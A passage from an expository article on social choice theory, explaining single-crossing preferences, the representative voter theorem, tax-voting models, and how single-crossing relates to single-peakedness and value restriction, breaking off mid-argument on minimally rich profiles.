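Real income taxes usually have several brackets, so their schedules are hard to order on a line. But if incomes are fixed, each voter prefers whichever schedule leaves them more after tax. If the graphs of after-tax income under any two schedules cross at most once, the profile is single-crossing when voters are ordered by income. Berliant and Boyer cite a proof that this property carries over between models with fixed incomes and models in which people choose how much to earn.

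In a related result, Gans and Smart conclude that majority voting has an equilibrium if every two tax schedules on offer are comparable. Two schedules are comparable if the same one produces a more equal distribution of after-tax income for every pre-tax distribution under which both raise the same revenue. Berliant and Boyer caution that this test was designed for incomes that do not respond to the tax. When people choose their incomes, some of the distributions that the test covers could never arise. For example, a schedule may create a range of incomes that nobody would choose, yet the test includes a population in which everyone's income is in that range.

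Many pairs of tax schedules cross more than once. One schedule might favour the poor and the rich at the expense of the middle, so its supporters are at both ends of the line. Berliant and Boyer write that we should not expect a Condorcet winner if voters can propose any schedule. Roberts avoided this problem by considering only flat taxes with a grant.

Taxes can be more varied if we consider only reforms to an existing tax. Bierbrauer, Boyer and Peichl (2021), as summarised by Berliant and Boyer, study monotonic reforms, in which the change in a person's tax bill either rises or falls steadily with income. The winners are then on one side of the income scale and the losers on the other. They found that reforms of the US federal income tax were mostly monotonic, and that the most common kind gave larger tax cuts to richer taxpayers. This suggests that income often separates winners from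 losers, though they studied how reforms affect tax bills, not how people vote.

### Policies with uncertain results

Voters often choose between policies without knowing exactly what each will bring. We can describe such a policy as a lottery over outcomes. A profile that is single-crossing for the outcomes may not be single-crossing for lotteries over them with the voters in the same order.

Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2022), in *Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments*, give an example with three outcomes. The worst is worth 0 to everyone, the best is worth 2 to everyone, and the middle one is worth θ² + 1/2 to a voter of type θ, where θ is between −1 and 1. All voters rank the three outcomes the same way, so the preference between any two of them never changes along the line. But voters disagree about whether the middle outcome is better than a coin flip between the best and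 the worst, which is worth 1 on average. Voters at −1 and 1 prefer the middle outcome, which is worth 1.5 to them, while a voter at 0 prefers the coin flip because the middle outcome is worth only 0.5 to that voter. The preference therefore switches twice along the line. In this example, sorting the voters by how much they value the middle outcome would restore single crossing, and order restriction allows this. Re-sorting isn't possible in a model that depends on the original order, perhaps because θ is a political position.

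Kartik and colleagues go on to characterise the utilities for which the gap between any two lotteries changes sign at most once. They must have the form

u(a, θ) = g₁(a)f₁(θ) + g₂(a)f₂(θ) + h(θ),

where a is the outcome, f₁ and f₂ each change sign at most once, and the relative weight on g₁ and g₂ shifts in one direction as θ rises. If there is a lowest and a highest type, this has a simple interpretation. We can represent every voter's preferences by a weighted average of the utilities of the two extreme types, with more weight on the highest type as θ rises.

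This requirement is demanding. Suppose a voter's loss on the left-right scale is the distance between the policy x and the voter's ideal point θ, raised to some power. Kartik and colleagues show that the requirement then holds for all lotteries only if the power is two. With that power, the expected value of −(x − θ)² depends on the lottery only through 2θ times the average of x, minus the average of x². The difference in expected value between two lotteries is therefore still linear in θ.

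Single-crossing also implies what is called interval choice, meaning that the voters who choose a given option from a list of any length form an unbroken block. With strict rankings, this holds because if two voters both like an option best, everyone between them also prefers it to each of the other options.

### Other votes

Public goods are another case where the voters can be ordered even when the alternatives can't. Saporiti's 2003 thesis points out that preferences need not be single-peaked if a public good becomes cheaper to produce as the quantity grows. Suppose a voter's share of the cost is 3 for one unit and 4 for two. A voter who values each unit at 2.5 would gain 1 from two units and lose 0.5 from one, so one unit is the worst choice. A voter who values each unit at 0.5 ranks two units last, and one who values each at 4 ranks none last. No ordering of the three quantities makes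 all three voters' preferences single-peaked, but the profile is single-crossing because utility is linear in the value a voter places on a unit.

Gans and Smart apply the condition to trade unions, whose members have to agree on what to seek in bargaining. Saporiti describes another application, due to Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson, in which a group chooses how many votes a future proposal will need to pass. Members do not yet know whether they will support the proposal, but they know how likely they are to. Those more likely to support it prefer a lower threshold, so the members line up by that probability.

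### When income is not enough

In all these models, voters differ in one relevant way and understand what the policies would do for them. *Single-crossing Implementation* (2019) points out that some voters may be unable to work out the consequences of each tax rate, and that the single-crossing property is fragile. One voter who misjudges one pair of rates can break it.

Income also predicts support for redistribution only imperfectly, as Gallice and Grillo discuss. In *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government*, Meltzer and Richard (1981) predicted that tax rates rise with the gap between average and median income, because the median voter then gains more from redistribution. Berliant and Boyer report that models of this kind have had limited success in explaining actual taxes. That doesn't refute single-crossing, since the prediction also assumes that voters care only about their own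 income and that policy follows the median voter. Economists have responded by adding other motives, such as hopes of a higher income later and a desire for fairness.

Voters can still be ordered by income when they have motives besides self-interest. Dhami and al-Nowaihi study voters who dislike having either less or more than others, and still use single-crossing to prove that a Condorcet winner exists. The order by income is more likely to fail if voters differ in how much they care about fairness. A rich voter who cares a great deal about it may join the poor in supporting a high tax rate that a self-interested middle-income voter opposes. If the vote is only about redistribution, sorting voters by their overall support for it may still give a valid order.

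When voters differ in two independent ways, there may be no valid order. Suppose income decides whether a voter prefers a to b, age decides whether the voter prefers c to d, and everyone prefers a and b to both c and d. If both income groups include young and old voters, the electorate contains all four rankings abcd, abdc, bacd and badc. This is the profile from the previous section in which any three voters are single-crossing but all four are not.

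## What does majority rule do when voters line up?

If an odd number of voters can be put in a valid order, majority rule ranks all the candidates exactly as the middle voter does, so that voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner. A voter whose ranking is identical to the majority relation is called a representative voter.

### The representative voter theorem

Let the number of voters be n = 2k − 1, so that voter k stands in the middle with k − 1 voters on each side. Take any two alternatives, and let x be the one that voter k prefers and y the other. The voters at the two ends can't both prefer y, because voter k would then interrupt the block of voters who prefer y. So at least one end voter prefers x, and so does everyone between that end and voter k. Including voter k, at least k voters prefer x, which is more than half of 2k − 1, so x beats y.

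Since this holds for every pair, the majority relation is voter k's ranking, so it can't contain a cycle. In the five-voter example (abcd, abdc, adbc, dacb, dcba), the middle voter is voter 3, whose ranking is adbc.

| Comparison | Prefer the first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a against d | voters 1 to 3 | a beats d, 3 to 2 |
| d against b | voters 3 to 5 | d beats b, 3 to 2 |
| b against c | voters 1 to 3 | b beats c, 3 to 2 |
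| a against b | voters 1 to 4 | a beats b, 4 to 1 |
| a against c | voters 1 to 4 | a beats c, 4 to 1 |
| d against c | voters 2 to 5 | d beats c, 4 to 1 |

Voter 3 is the only voter who belongs to all six majorities.

The theorem's usual name comes from Rothstein's *Representative Voter Theorems* (1991). Saporiti traces earlier versions to Roberts' work on taxes and to Grandmont, whose version also covers voters who differ in several dimensions. With several dimensions, a voter's ranking is the majority relation if the voter's characteristic is a median in every direction, a much more demanding condition than being in the middle of a line.

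Anyone who knows the order of the voters can learn the result of every pairwise vote by asking one person. With ten alternatives, that person's ranking gives the results of all 45 pairwise votes. Rothstein also points out that if a representative voter exists, empirical researchers can study the electorate's decisions as though one person had made them, and suggests a way to estimate how that person votes.

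The theorem also limits what an agenda-setter can do. In the three-voter cycle, whoever chose the order of the votes could choose the winner. In a single-crossing election with an odd number of voters, the middle voter's favourite wins whatever the order, as long as everyone votes for the alternative they prefer at each step. If that favourite drops out, the same voter's next choice wins, because deleting an alternative doesn't change the order of the voters. In the example, d wins if a withdraws, and b wins if d also withdraws.

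### Two voters in the middle

When n = 2k, x beats y exactly when the two middle voters, k and k + 1, both prefer x to y. If they both do, the block of voters who prefer x contains them and reaches at least one end of the line, so it has at least k + 1 members and x wins. If they disagree, the preference switches between them, so k voters prefer each candidate and x and y tie.

"Beats" is therefore still transitive. If x beats y and y beats z, then both middle voters prefer x to y and y to z, so both prefer x to z. Ties need not be transitive. If voter 3 leaves the five-voter example, the two middle voters have the rankings abdc and dacb. Both rank a above b and c, and d above c, but they disagree about the other three pairs. So a ties with d and d ties with b, but a beats b by 3 votes to 1.

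The number of ties equals the swap distance between the two middle rankings. If the middle voters have the same ranking, there are no ties and both are representative voters. If their rankings differ, neither matches the majority relation exactly. For even numbers of voters, Rothstein uses a looser definition, which requires only that the alternative a representative voter prefers in any pair does not lose. Both middle voters meet this definition because at least half of the electorate shares each of their preferences.

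The favourite of each of the two middle voters is a weak Condorcet winner, and if they share a favourite, it beats every other alternative. A compromise that is neither voter's favourite can also be unbeaten. For example, if the middle voters have the rankings abc and cba, all three alternatives tie, so b is unbeaten too.

As with single-peaked preferences, we can break the ties by adding a phantom voter, provided the phantom's ranking fits somewhere in the line. If the phantom is to the left of both middle voters, voter k becomes the new middle voter. If it is to the right of both, voter k + 1 does. If it is between them, the phantom's ranking becomes the majority relation.

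### Why single-peakedness promises less

With an odd number of voters, single-peaked preferences also produce a majority relation without cycles, but it may not match any voter's ranking. Elkind and colleagues give an example with the rankings abcd, bcda and cbad, which are single-peaked on the axis a, b, c, d. The median peak is b, which belongs to voter 2, and b is the Condorcet winner. Of the other candidates, c beats both a and d, and a beats d by 2 votes to 1. The majority relation is therefore bcad, which is no voter's ranking. Voter 2's ranking differs from it only in placing d above a.

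We can see why by removing the winners one at a time. With b gone, the voters' favourites are a, c and c, so the median peak is c, held by voters 2 and 3. With c gone too, only a and d are left, and voters 1 and 3 outvote voter 2. The median peak wins each round, but different voters hold it in different rounds. No order of these voters makes the profile single-crossing, because a voter who disagrees with both others about a pair can't stand between them, and each voter does so about some pair: voter 1 about a and b, voter 2 about a and d, and voter 3 about b and c.

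If the voters' preferences are single-peaked, the majority relation is single-peaked on the same axis, by an argument that Elkind and colleagues take from Moulin. Let w be the Condorcet winner, and let x and y be two alternatives to its right, with x nearer to w. More than half of the voters have their peaks at w or further left, so they prefer x to y, and x beats y. The same reasoning applies on the left. The majority ranking is therefore one that a single-peaked voter could have, though possibly no voter in the electorate has it.

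When preferences are single-crossing, that voter is a member of the electorate. Clearwater, Puppe and Slinko (2015) draw the same contrast in *Generalizing the Single-Crossing Property on Lines and Trees to Intermediate Preferences* before extending the theory from lines of voters to trees and other networks.

Rothstein notes that the median voter on the axis does hold the majority ranking if preferences are symmetric in a suitable sense. Suppose voters and alternatives have positions on a scale and everyone prefers the nearer of two alternatives. The midpoint between any two alternatives then separates their supporters, and the side that contains the median voter always has a majority. Without symmetry, two voters at nearly the same place can disagree about whether it is worse to go too far left or too far right, and the median voter may be in the minority on such questions.

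### Arrow's conditions and Kemeny's rule

Like single-peakedness, single-crossing offers a way around Arrow's theorem. Suppose an odd number of voters take their rankings from one complete single-crossing list, such as

abcd, abdc, adbc, dabc, dacb, dcab, dcba.

In a single-crossing election, pairwise majority voting always returns a ranking from the same list. If everyone prefers x to y, so does the middle voter, and the result ranks x above y. The result for x and y depends only on how voters compare those two. With three or more voters, no voter always gets their way, since a voter who holds abcd while everyone else holds dcba loses every comparison. Majority voting therefore meets all of Arrow's conditions except the requirement to accept every profile.

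Majority rule isn't the only procedure that depends only on how voters compare the two alternatives in question and never produces a cycle. Puppe and Slinko adapt earlier work by Klaus Nehring and Puppe to describe a family of such procedures. The simplest adopt the ranking of the voter at some fixed place in the line, such as second from the left. With five voters, an alternative with its supporters on the left then needs only two votes to win a comparison, while one with its supporters on the right needs four. In the five-voter example, this procedure gives the ranking abdc. Only the middle place sets the same threshold for both sides.

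Kemeny's rule also selects the middle voter's ranking. It chooses the ranking with the smallest total swap distance to the voters' rankings, which is the one that overrules the fewest individual preferences between pairs of candidates. For each pair, siding with the majority overrules fewer voters than siding with the minority, so if the majority relation is itself a ranking and has no ties, no other ranking can do as well.

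On a single-crossing profile, we can also see this from the distances along the line. In the five-voter example, the voters are at distances 0, 1, 2, 4 and 6 from voter 1. The total distance to all five voters is 9 from voter 3, 10 from voter 2 and 11 from voter 4. Kemeny's rule picks the median position, just as the median of a list of numbers has the smallest total distance to those numbers.

With an even number of voters, several rankings can tie under Kemeny's rule. Elkind and colleagues show that the tied rankings are exactly those that agree with every strict majority. Without voter 3, five rankings tie in the example: abdc, adbc, adcb, dabc and dacb. Each contradicts nine of the voters' pairwise preferences.

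### Is the representative voter a dictator?

The proof that nobody's preferences always prevail relied on voters being free to take any ranking from the list. The conclusion changes if we fix the voters' order in advance. Suppose we line up five taxpayers by income and allow only profiles that are single-crossing in that order. The majority relation is then always the third taxpayer's ranking, so the third taxpayer is a dictator by Arrow's definition.

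This dictator, voter 3, has a limited choice, though, because voter 3's ranking must lie between those of voters 2 and 4. If these are abdc and dacb, as in the five-voter example, voter 3 must agree with both that a is better than b and c, and that d is better than c. That leaves only the five rankings that tied under Kemeny's rule. Voter 3 decides only the other three comparisons, on which the other four voters split two against two, much as a chair with a casting vote breaks ties.

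A true dictator would prevail whatever the other voters wanted, whereas voter 3 prevails because of being in the middle. Suppose voter 3 switches to dcba while the others keep their rankings. The original order no longer works, so a model with a fixed order would exclude this profile. But the voters can still line up in a new order, with the rankings abcd, abdc, dacb, dcba and dcba. Voter 4 is now in the middle, so the majority relation is dacb rather than voter 3's dcba.

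This kind of change is part of the model if voters can hold any ranking from a fixed single-crossing list. Three voters can form 343 profiles from the seven rankings listed above, and each voter's ranking is the majority relation in 161 of them. These counts add up to more than 343 because voters can share a ranking. Saporiti calls a rule a "positional dictator" if it always picks the favourite at a fixed place in the order, such as the median. He stresses that the dictator is a position, which different people can occupy in different profiles.

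Which description fits depends on why the voters line up. The same people may be in the middle for years if the order comes from income, but different people can be there from one vote to the next if it comes from opinions that people revise. Even a fixed order by income doesn't apply to questions on which people divide along other lines, so a voter who is in the middle on taxes may be far from the middle on immigration.

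### How good is the news for democracy?

In a single-crossing election, a group can make consistent decisions with a majority behind each of them. It can also delegate those decisions without changing them. Saporiti and Tohmé propose a procedure in which the voters first choose a representative from among themselves, and the representative then chooses the policy. If they choose the middle voter, the policy will be the one that majority voting would have selected, whichever alternatives turn out to be available. (Whether voters have reason to be honest along the way is a separate question.)

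Majority rule can be consistent and still let some voters win more often than others. In the five-voter example, voter 3 is on the winning side of all six comparisons, voter 2 of five, voters 1 and 4 of four each, and voter 5 of two. On either side of the middle, a voter further out never wins more comparisons than one closer in, because the further voter disagrees with the middle voter wherever the closer one does, and possibly on other comparisons too. If the order stays the same from one decision to the next, the voters at the ends can lose repeatedly.

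The middle voter also depends on who votes. If voters 1 and 2 stay at home, voter 4 becomes the representative voter of the remaining three, and the majority relation changes from adbc to dacb. Likewise, if poorer citizens vote less often than richer ones, a model that orders voters by income should use the middle voter among those who vote, who will be richer than the middle of the population. The representative voter is representative only in having the same preferences as the majority of those who vote.

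### Majorities and total welfare

Pairwise majority voting ignores how much each voter gains or loses, so the middle voter's favourite need not maximise total welfare. The model with three tax rates illustrates this if we leave out the fixed cost of running a tax.

| Voter | Utility at 0% | Utility at 20% | Utility at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| w² = 1 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
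| w² = 4.5 | 2.25 | 1.76 | 1.29 |
| Total | 3.00 | 2.88 | 2.52 |

The two less productive voters both rank the tax rates 40-20-0, so this is the majority relation. Ranking the rates by total utility gives the opposite order. Raising the tax from 20% to 40% increases the middle voter's utility by 0.02 and the least productive voter's by 0.09, but reduces the most productive voter's by 0.47. The total falls because people earn less when the tax is higher.

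40% could still be the right choice. Utilities here are measured in units of income, so adding them up treats a unit as equally valuable to rich and poor. Someone who cares most about the worst-off voter would also choose 40%. But the case for 40% would have to rest on a view about fairness, since the theorem shows only that a majority prefers it.

### Other voting rules

The theorem is about pairwise majorities, and most elections don't compare alternatives two at a time. Under plurality rule, each voter names one alternative and the one with the most votes wins. Consider nine voters in this order:

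| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | abc |
| 5 | bac |
| 6 | bca |
| 7 to 9 | cba |

The profile is single-crossing, and voter 5 is in the middle. Alternative b beats a by 5 votes to 4 and c by 6 votes to 3. But a wins under plurality rule, with 4 votes to c's 3 and b's 2.

A runoff doesn't elect b, the middle voter's favourite, either. It eliminates b, which has the fewest first places, and a then beats c by 5 votes to 4. Instant runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places, gives the same result here. b loses because many voters rank it second but few rank it first. Such failures may not be typical. Elkind and colleagues cite experiments in which instant runoff voting was likely to elect the Condorcet winner on random single-peaked profiles, and the profile above is also single-peaked.

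Rules that use the whole ranking can also fail to elect the middle voter's favourite. The Borda rule gives an alternative one point for every alternative a voter ranks below it. If three voters rank the alternatives abc and two rank them bca, the middle voter's favourite is a, which is also the first choice of a majority. Yet a gets 6 points and b gets 7, so b wins.

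## Is single-crossing a special case of single-peakedness, or the reverse?

Neither condition implies the other, though people sometimes describe one as a generalisation of the other because both involve a line and both make majority rule consistent. Some single-crossing profiles are not single-peaked, and vice versa, so Elkind and colleagues call the two conditions logically independent. Each therefore needs its own theorem about majority rule. Black's median voter theorem does not cover the taxpayers in Roberts' model, and the representative voter theorem does not cover every committee that Black had in mind.

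### A counterexample in each direction

The rankings abc, cab and cba form a single-crossing profile in that order. Candidate c moves above both a and b after the first voter, b moves above a after the second, and no pair switches again. The profile is not single-peaked, because a, b and c each come last for one voter, and only the candidates at the two ends of an axis can come last.

With four alternatives, two voters are enough to form a profile that is single-crossing but not single-peaked. Any two voters form a single-crossing profile, but no axis makes both adbc and cdba single-peaked.

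For the opposite direction, take four voters with the rankings abcd, abdc, bacd and badc. They are single-peaked on the axis c, b, a, d. This axis requires only that voters with peak a prefer b to c and that voters with peak b prefer a to d, and these voters do.

This profile, the earlier example in which voters' preferences depend on income for one pair of candidates and on age for another, is not single-crossing. Comparing a with b splits the four voters into two pairs, and the voters in each pair must be adjacent. Comparing c with d does the same but produces two different pairs, so four pairs of voters would have to be adjacent, while a line of four voters has only three adjacent pairs.

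On the axis c, b, a, d, we can call a and b the moderates and c and d the extremes. Single-peakedness does not restrict how voters compare candidates on opposite sides of their peak, so voters with the same preference between the moderates can differ on the extremes. A single-peaked profile can therefore contain all four combinations of these two preferences. In a single-crossing profile, the preference between any two candidates switches at most once along the line of voters. The switch between the moderates and the switch between the extremes divide the line into at most three parts, so at least one of the four combinations must be missing.

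We can also get a counterexample by counting. With four alternatives, eight rankings are single-peaked on a given axis, but a single-crossing profile contains at most seven different rankings. A profile containing all eight is therefore single-peaked but not single-crossing.

Three voters are enough for a counterexample in this direction too, as the profile abcd, bcda, cbad from the previous section shows. Any such counterexample needs at least four alternatives, because every single-peaked profile with three alternatives is single-crossing.

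### Six rankings on a hexagon

To see why, we can put the six rankings of a, b and c at the corners of a hexagon so that neighbouring corners differ by one swap. The rows of the table go once around the hexagon, and the swap in the last row leads back to abc.

| Ranking | First | Last | Swap that leads to the next ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | a | c | b and c |
| acb | a | b | a and c |
| cab | c | b | a and b |
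| cba | c | a | b and c |
| bca | b | a | a and c |
| bac | b | c | a and b |

Opposite corners of the hexagon hold opposite rankings, such as abc and cba. Each pair of alternatives swaps on two opposite sides, so three steps in one direction swap each of the three pairs once.

A single-crossing profile of three alternatives fits within four consecutive corners. We saw earlier that we can extend any single-crossing profile to a complete list, in which each step swaps two adjacent alternatives and no pair swaps twice. With three alternatives, a complete list has four rankings, and each step goes to a neighbouring corner. No step can return to the previous corner, because the same pair would then swap twice, so the list runs through four consecutive corners. Conversely, any profile whose rankings all lie on four consecutive corners is single-crossing when its voters are ordered by corner.

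There are six such stretches, and each omits two neighbouring corners. Those corners are the only two rankings that put a particular candidate first, or the only two that put a particular candidate last. Each stretch therefore contains every ranking that does not put that candidate in that position.

| Stretch | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| cba, bca, bac, abc | b is never last |
| acb, cab, cba, bca | c is never last |
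| bac, abc, acb, cab | a is never last |
| abc, acb, cab, cba | b is never first |
| bca, bac, abc, acb | c is never first |
| cab, cba, bca, bac | a is never first |

A profile of three alternatives is single-peaked exactly when some alternative is never ranked last, and that alternative goes in the middle of the axis. If b is in the middle, the possible rankings are abc, bac, bca and cba. Each pair of alternatives switches order only once along this sequence, so every single-peaked profile of three alternatives is also single-crossing. If some alternative is never ranked first, the profile is single-caved, which means that reversing every voter's ranking makes it single-peaked.

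In a single-caved profile, the alternatives can be ordered along an axis so that each voter has a least favourite and, on either side of it, prefers alternatives that are further away. Reversing every ranking makes the profile single-peaked. Elkind and colleagues give the example of choosing a site for a polluting factory, which people want as far from their homes as possible. Some authors call such preferences single-dipped.

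The three taxpayers who had to cover the fixed cost of running a tax also have single-caved preferences. They rank the tax rates 40-20-0, 0-40-20 and 0-20-40, so none of them ranks 20% first.

The hexagon also shows what happens to the middle alternative when the other two change places. Suppose the line of voters starts at abc and ends at cba. Alternatives a and c can swap only when they are adjacent, so b must first move out from between them. It can rise to the top, giving abc, bac, bca, cba, or drop to the bottom, giving abc, acb, cab, cba. Single-crossing allows both. Under single-peakedness b can only rise, because at most two of the three alternatives can be ranked last, and a and c already are, in cba and abc.

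If we reverse every ranking in a single-crossing profile, it remains single-crossing. The voters who preferred x to y now prefer y to x, but they are still next to each other in the voter order. Single-peakedness lacks this symmetry because it limits which alternatives can come last but not which can come first.

### More than three alternatives

The five-voter example (abcd, abdc, adbc, dacb, dcba) is single-caved on the axis a, b, c, d. But with four or more alternatives, a single-crossing profile may be neither single-peaked nor single-caved. One example is

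abcd, acbd, dcba.

The second voter disagrees with the first only about b and c, and the third disagrees with the first about every pair, so the order of each pair switches exactly once across the three voters. The election is not single-peaked, because each of a, b and c is ranked last among those three by some voter. It is not single-caved either, since each of b, c and d is ranked first among those three by some voter. Every group of three alternatives is still single-peaked or single-caved, but neither pattern holds for every group.

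*Outer Diversity of Condorcet Domains* (Faliszewski, Jabrocki and colleagues, 2026) places single-crossing sets of rankings in a larger class called peak-pit domains. In a peak-pit domain, any three alternatives include one that is never ranked first among the three or one that is never ranked last. If an odd number of voters all have rankings from a peak-pit domain, there is no majority cycle.

They also note that a single-crossing set can typically be enlarged without allowing a cycle. For example, the complete single-crossing list abcd, abdc, adbc, dabc, dacb, dcab, dcba contains every ranking that is single-caved on the axis a, b, c, d except adcb. If we add adcb, the eight rankings are no longer single-crossing, but majority voting still can't produce a cycle when the number of voters is odd.

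### Value restriction

The economist Amartya Sen proposed a broader condition in 1966. A profile is value-restricted if every three alternatives include one that no voter ranks first among the three, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last.

We can find all the possibilities on the hexagon. The rankings in the Condorcet cycle abc, cab, bca occupy every other corner, and its mirror image acb, cba, bac occupies the rest. To avoid both cycles, a set of rankings must omit at least one corner from each, which we can do in nine ways. In six of them, the two omitted corners are neighbours, and what remains is one of the six stretches. In the other three, they are opposite each other. Omitting abc and cba, for instance, leaves

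acb, cab, bca, bac,

in which b is never second.

This pattern arises naturally when voters group the candidates. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, voters rank cities by continent first. If b is Austin and a and c are Lisbon and Madrid, then Austin comes either before both European cities or after both. Voters who agree on the continent can still disagree about Lisbon and Madrid, so all four rankings can occur. If all four do, the profile is not single-crossing because, as in the example with moderate and extreme candidates, the voters split two against two on each question, but in different ways.

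With three alternatives, a profile that contains no cycle of rankings (such as abc, bca, cab) can fail to be single-crossing only if it has at least four different rankings. Three voters have at most three, so every three-voter profile without a cycle is single-crossing. Of the 216 possible profiles, 12 are cycles and the other 204 are single-crossing. Of those 204, 168 are also single-peaked, and the remaining 36 are single-caved (single-peaked once every ranking is reversed) but not single-peaked.

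Value restriction makes majority rule consistent when the number of voters is odd. As we saw at the start, a majority cycle over x, y and z requires voters with the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy, and a value-restricted profile never contains all three.

When the set of permitted rankings is fixed in advance, value restriction is also the weakest condition that rules out majority cycles for an odd number of voters. Suppose the set contains abc, bca and cab, and there are 2s + 3 voters, where s ≥ 0. If s + 1 voters have the ranking abc, s + 1 have bca and one has cab, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. But a single profile can avoid a cycle without being value-restricted. For example, if five voters have the rankings abc, bca, cab, cab and cab, the three who agree form a majority, so the majority relation is cab.

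Elkind and colleagues report that some authors consider single-peakedness less interesting because value restriction permits more profiles and gives the same guarantee. Elkind and colleagues reply that value restriction provides too little structure for other purposes, such as computing committees efficiently. It also doesn't guarantee a representative voter, since all single-peaked profiles are value-restricted and some of them lack one.

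### Why a result about three alternatives doesn't extend to more

In *Order restricted preferences and majority rule*, Rothstein found that, for three alternatives at a time, order restriction (single-crossing, for strict rankings) is weaker than single-peakedness and stronger than value restriction.

This is because, on the hexagon, single-peaked profiles fit within one of three stretches, and single-crossing profiles within one of six. Value-restricted profiles fit within one of those six stretches or one of the three sets of rankings in which some alternative is never second.

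Single-crossing is not weaker than single-peakedness in elections with more than three alternatives. In the single-peaked profile abcd, abdc, bacd, badc, we can find a valid order of the voters for any three alternatives, but no single order works for all four.

| Alternatives | Rankings of voters 1 to 4 | Voters who must stand together |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | abc, abc, bac, bac | 1 with 2, and 3 with 4 |
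| a, b, d | abd, abd, bad, bad | 1 with 2, and 3 with 4 |
| a, c, d | acd, adc, acd, adc | 1 with 3, and 2 with 4 |
| b, c, d | bcd, bdc, bcd, bdc | 1 with 3, and 2 with 4 |

The order 1, 2, 3, 4 works in the first two rows and the order 1, 3, 2, 4 works in the last two, but no order works in all four.

Axes can conflict in the same way. In the profile adbc, cdba, any three alternatives include one that neither voter ranks last among the three, so every three have an axis that works for them, but we already know that no axis works for all four.

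Faliszewski and colleagues distinguish Black's single-peakedness, which requires one axis for all the candidates, from Arrow's looser version, which requires only that any three candidates include one that no voter ranks last of the three. With six candidates, 40 maximal sets of rankings satisfy Arrow's condition, if sets that differ only by renaming the candidates are counted once, and Black's is one of them.

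Arrow's version of single-peakedness implies that every group of three alternatives has a valid voter ordering, which implies value restriction. The first implication fails when we require a single axis and a single voter ordering for all the alternatives. The profile abcd, abdc, bacd, badc has a common axis but no common voter ordering, and the profile adbc, cdba has a common voter ordering but no common axis.

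The other half of Rothstein's comparison does extend to any number of alternatives. A single-crossing profile remains single-crossing when we delete all but three alternatives, so it is value-restricted. Single-peaked profiles are also value-restricted, since any three alternatives include one that no voter ranks last among them.

### Comparing the two structures

Both conditions require certain groups to form unbroken blocks on a line. In a single-crossing profile, the voters who prefer x to y form a block, for every x and y. In a single-peaked profile, each voter's favourite two alternatives form a block on the axis, as do the favourite three, four and so on. Each voter's next choice is always adjacent to the alternatives already chosen, because otherwise the voter would be passing over an alternative closer to the peak.

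| | Single-peaked | Single-crossing |
|---|---|---|
| What we put in order | Alternatives | Voters |
| Can we check each ranking on its own? | Yes, once we fix an axis | No, even if we fix the order of the voters |
| What happens if we reverse every ranking? | The profile becomes single-caved | The profile stays single-crossing |
| Most rankings that can occur together | 2^(m−1) | m(m−1)/2 + 1 |

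We can check rankings one at a time for single-peakedness only after we fix an axis. The rankings abc, bca and cab are each single-peaked on some axis, but no axis works for all three.

Fixing a complete list of rankings plays the same role for single-crossing as fixing an axis does for single-peakedness, but such a list is usually much shorter than the list of rankings an axis permits.

| Alternatives | All rankings | Single-peaked on one axis | Single-crossing |
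|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 16 | 11 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 512 | 46 |

With three alternatives, a single-peaked or single-crossing domain can contain at most four rankings, which are consecutive on the hexagon of all six. Each additional alternative doubles the single-peaked maximum, while the single-crossing maximum grows roughly with the square of m, the number of alternatives.

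Value restriction allows somewhat larger sets of rankings. Elkind and colleagues give maximum sizes of 9 for four alternatives, 20 for five and 45 for six. For eight alternatives, Faliszewski and colleagues report a maximum of 224, compared with 128 for single-peaked rankings and 29 for single-crossing ones.

A larger set of rankings doesn't always represent voters' views better. Faliszewski and colleagues measure how far a random ranking is, on average, from the nearest permitted one. By this measure, the set of 224 rankings does worse than some sets of 128, because its rankings are less evenly spread.

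The smaller number in the last column also doesn't make single-crossing a special case of single-peakedness, since there are many more complete lists than axes. Four alternatives have 12 axes, counting an axis and its reverse as one, but 192 complete single-crossing lists. Each of the 24 rankings can reach its reverse by 16 sequences of swaps, which gives 384 lists, and half of that is 192 because every list is counted once from each end.

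Whether more profiles are single-crossing or single-peaked depends on the number of voters. With four alternatives and two voters, all 576 profiles are single-crossing, but some are not single-peaked. With the same four alternatives but n voters, at most 192 × 7^n profiles are single-crossing, while at least 8^n are single-peaked, since a single axis allows that many. Single-peaked profiles must therefore outnumber single-crossing ones when there are 40 or more voters.

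### Conditions that cover both

A looser version of single-peakedness need not include all single-crossing profiles. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Proportionality in Structured Committee Elections* (Avramidis, de Berg and Schmidt-Kraepelin, 2026) defines one such version, antichain single-peakedness, for voters who assign a numerical value to each candidate. One candidate dominates another if every voter values it at least as highly and at least one voter values it more. Antichain single-peakedness requires an axis on which preferences are single-peaked within every group of candidates in which no member dominates another. A voter's preferences can therefore have a valley along the axis, but only if one of the candidates forming the valley dominates another.

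They show with an example that this looser condition doesn't cover single-crossing either. Three voters' values give the rankings abc, acb and cba, which are single-crossing in that order. No candidate dominates another, so the condition requires all three to be single-peaked together. This is impossible because each candidate is ranked last by one voter, and in a single-peaked profile the middle candidate of three is never ranked last.

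Value restriction covers both conditions but does not involve a line. Top monotonicity also generalises both, and it keeps a line. Barberà and Moreno (2011), in *Top monotonicity*, present it as a common root of single-peakedness and single-crossing. It is weaker than both, although Elkind and colleagues list it among the conditions that are stronger. *A Taxonomy of Non-dictatorial Unidimensional Domains* (2022) explains that it relaxes single-peakedness by allowing voters some flexibility in ranking an alternative that is nobody's first choice.

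The profile abc, cab, cba is single-crossing but not single-peaked. On the axis a, b, c, it fails only because the second voter ranks b below both of its neighbours, and b is nobody's first choice. A single-crossing profile in which every alternative is some voter's first choice can't contain such a valley, so it is single-peaked.

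## When does an election have both properties?

A profile is minimally rich if every alternative is some voter's first choice. Some authors call such profiles narcissistic, because they arise when the voters are the candidates and each ranks herself first. A single-crossing profile that is minimally rich is also single-peaked, and the first voter's ranking can serve as the axis.

### Why first choices matter

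Suppose the first voter in the line ranks x above y and y above z, and some voter j ranks y last among the three. Because the profile is minimally rich, some voter k ranks y first.

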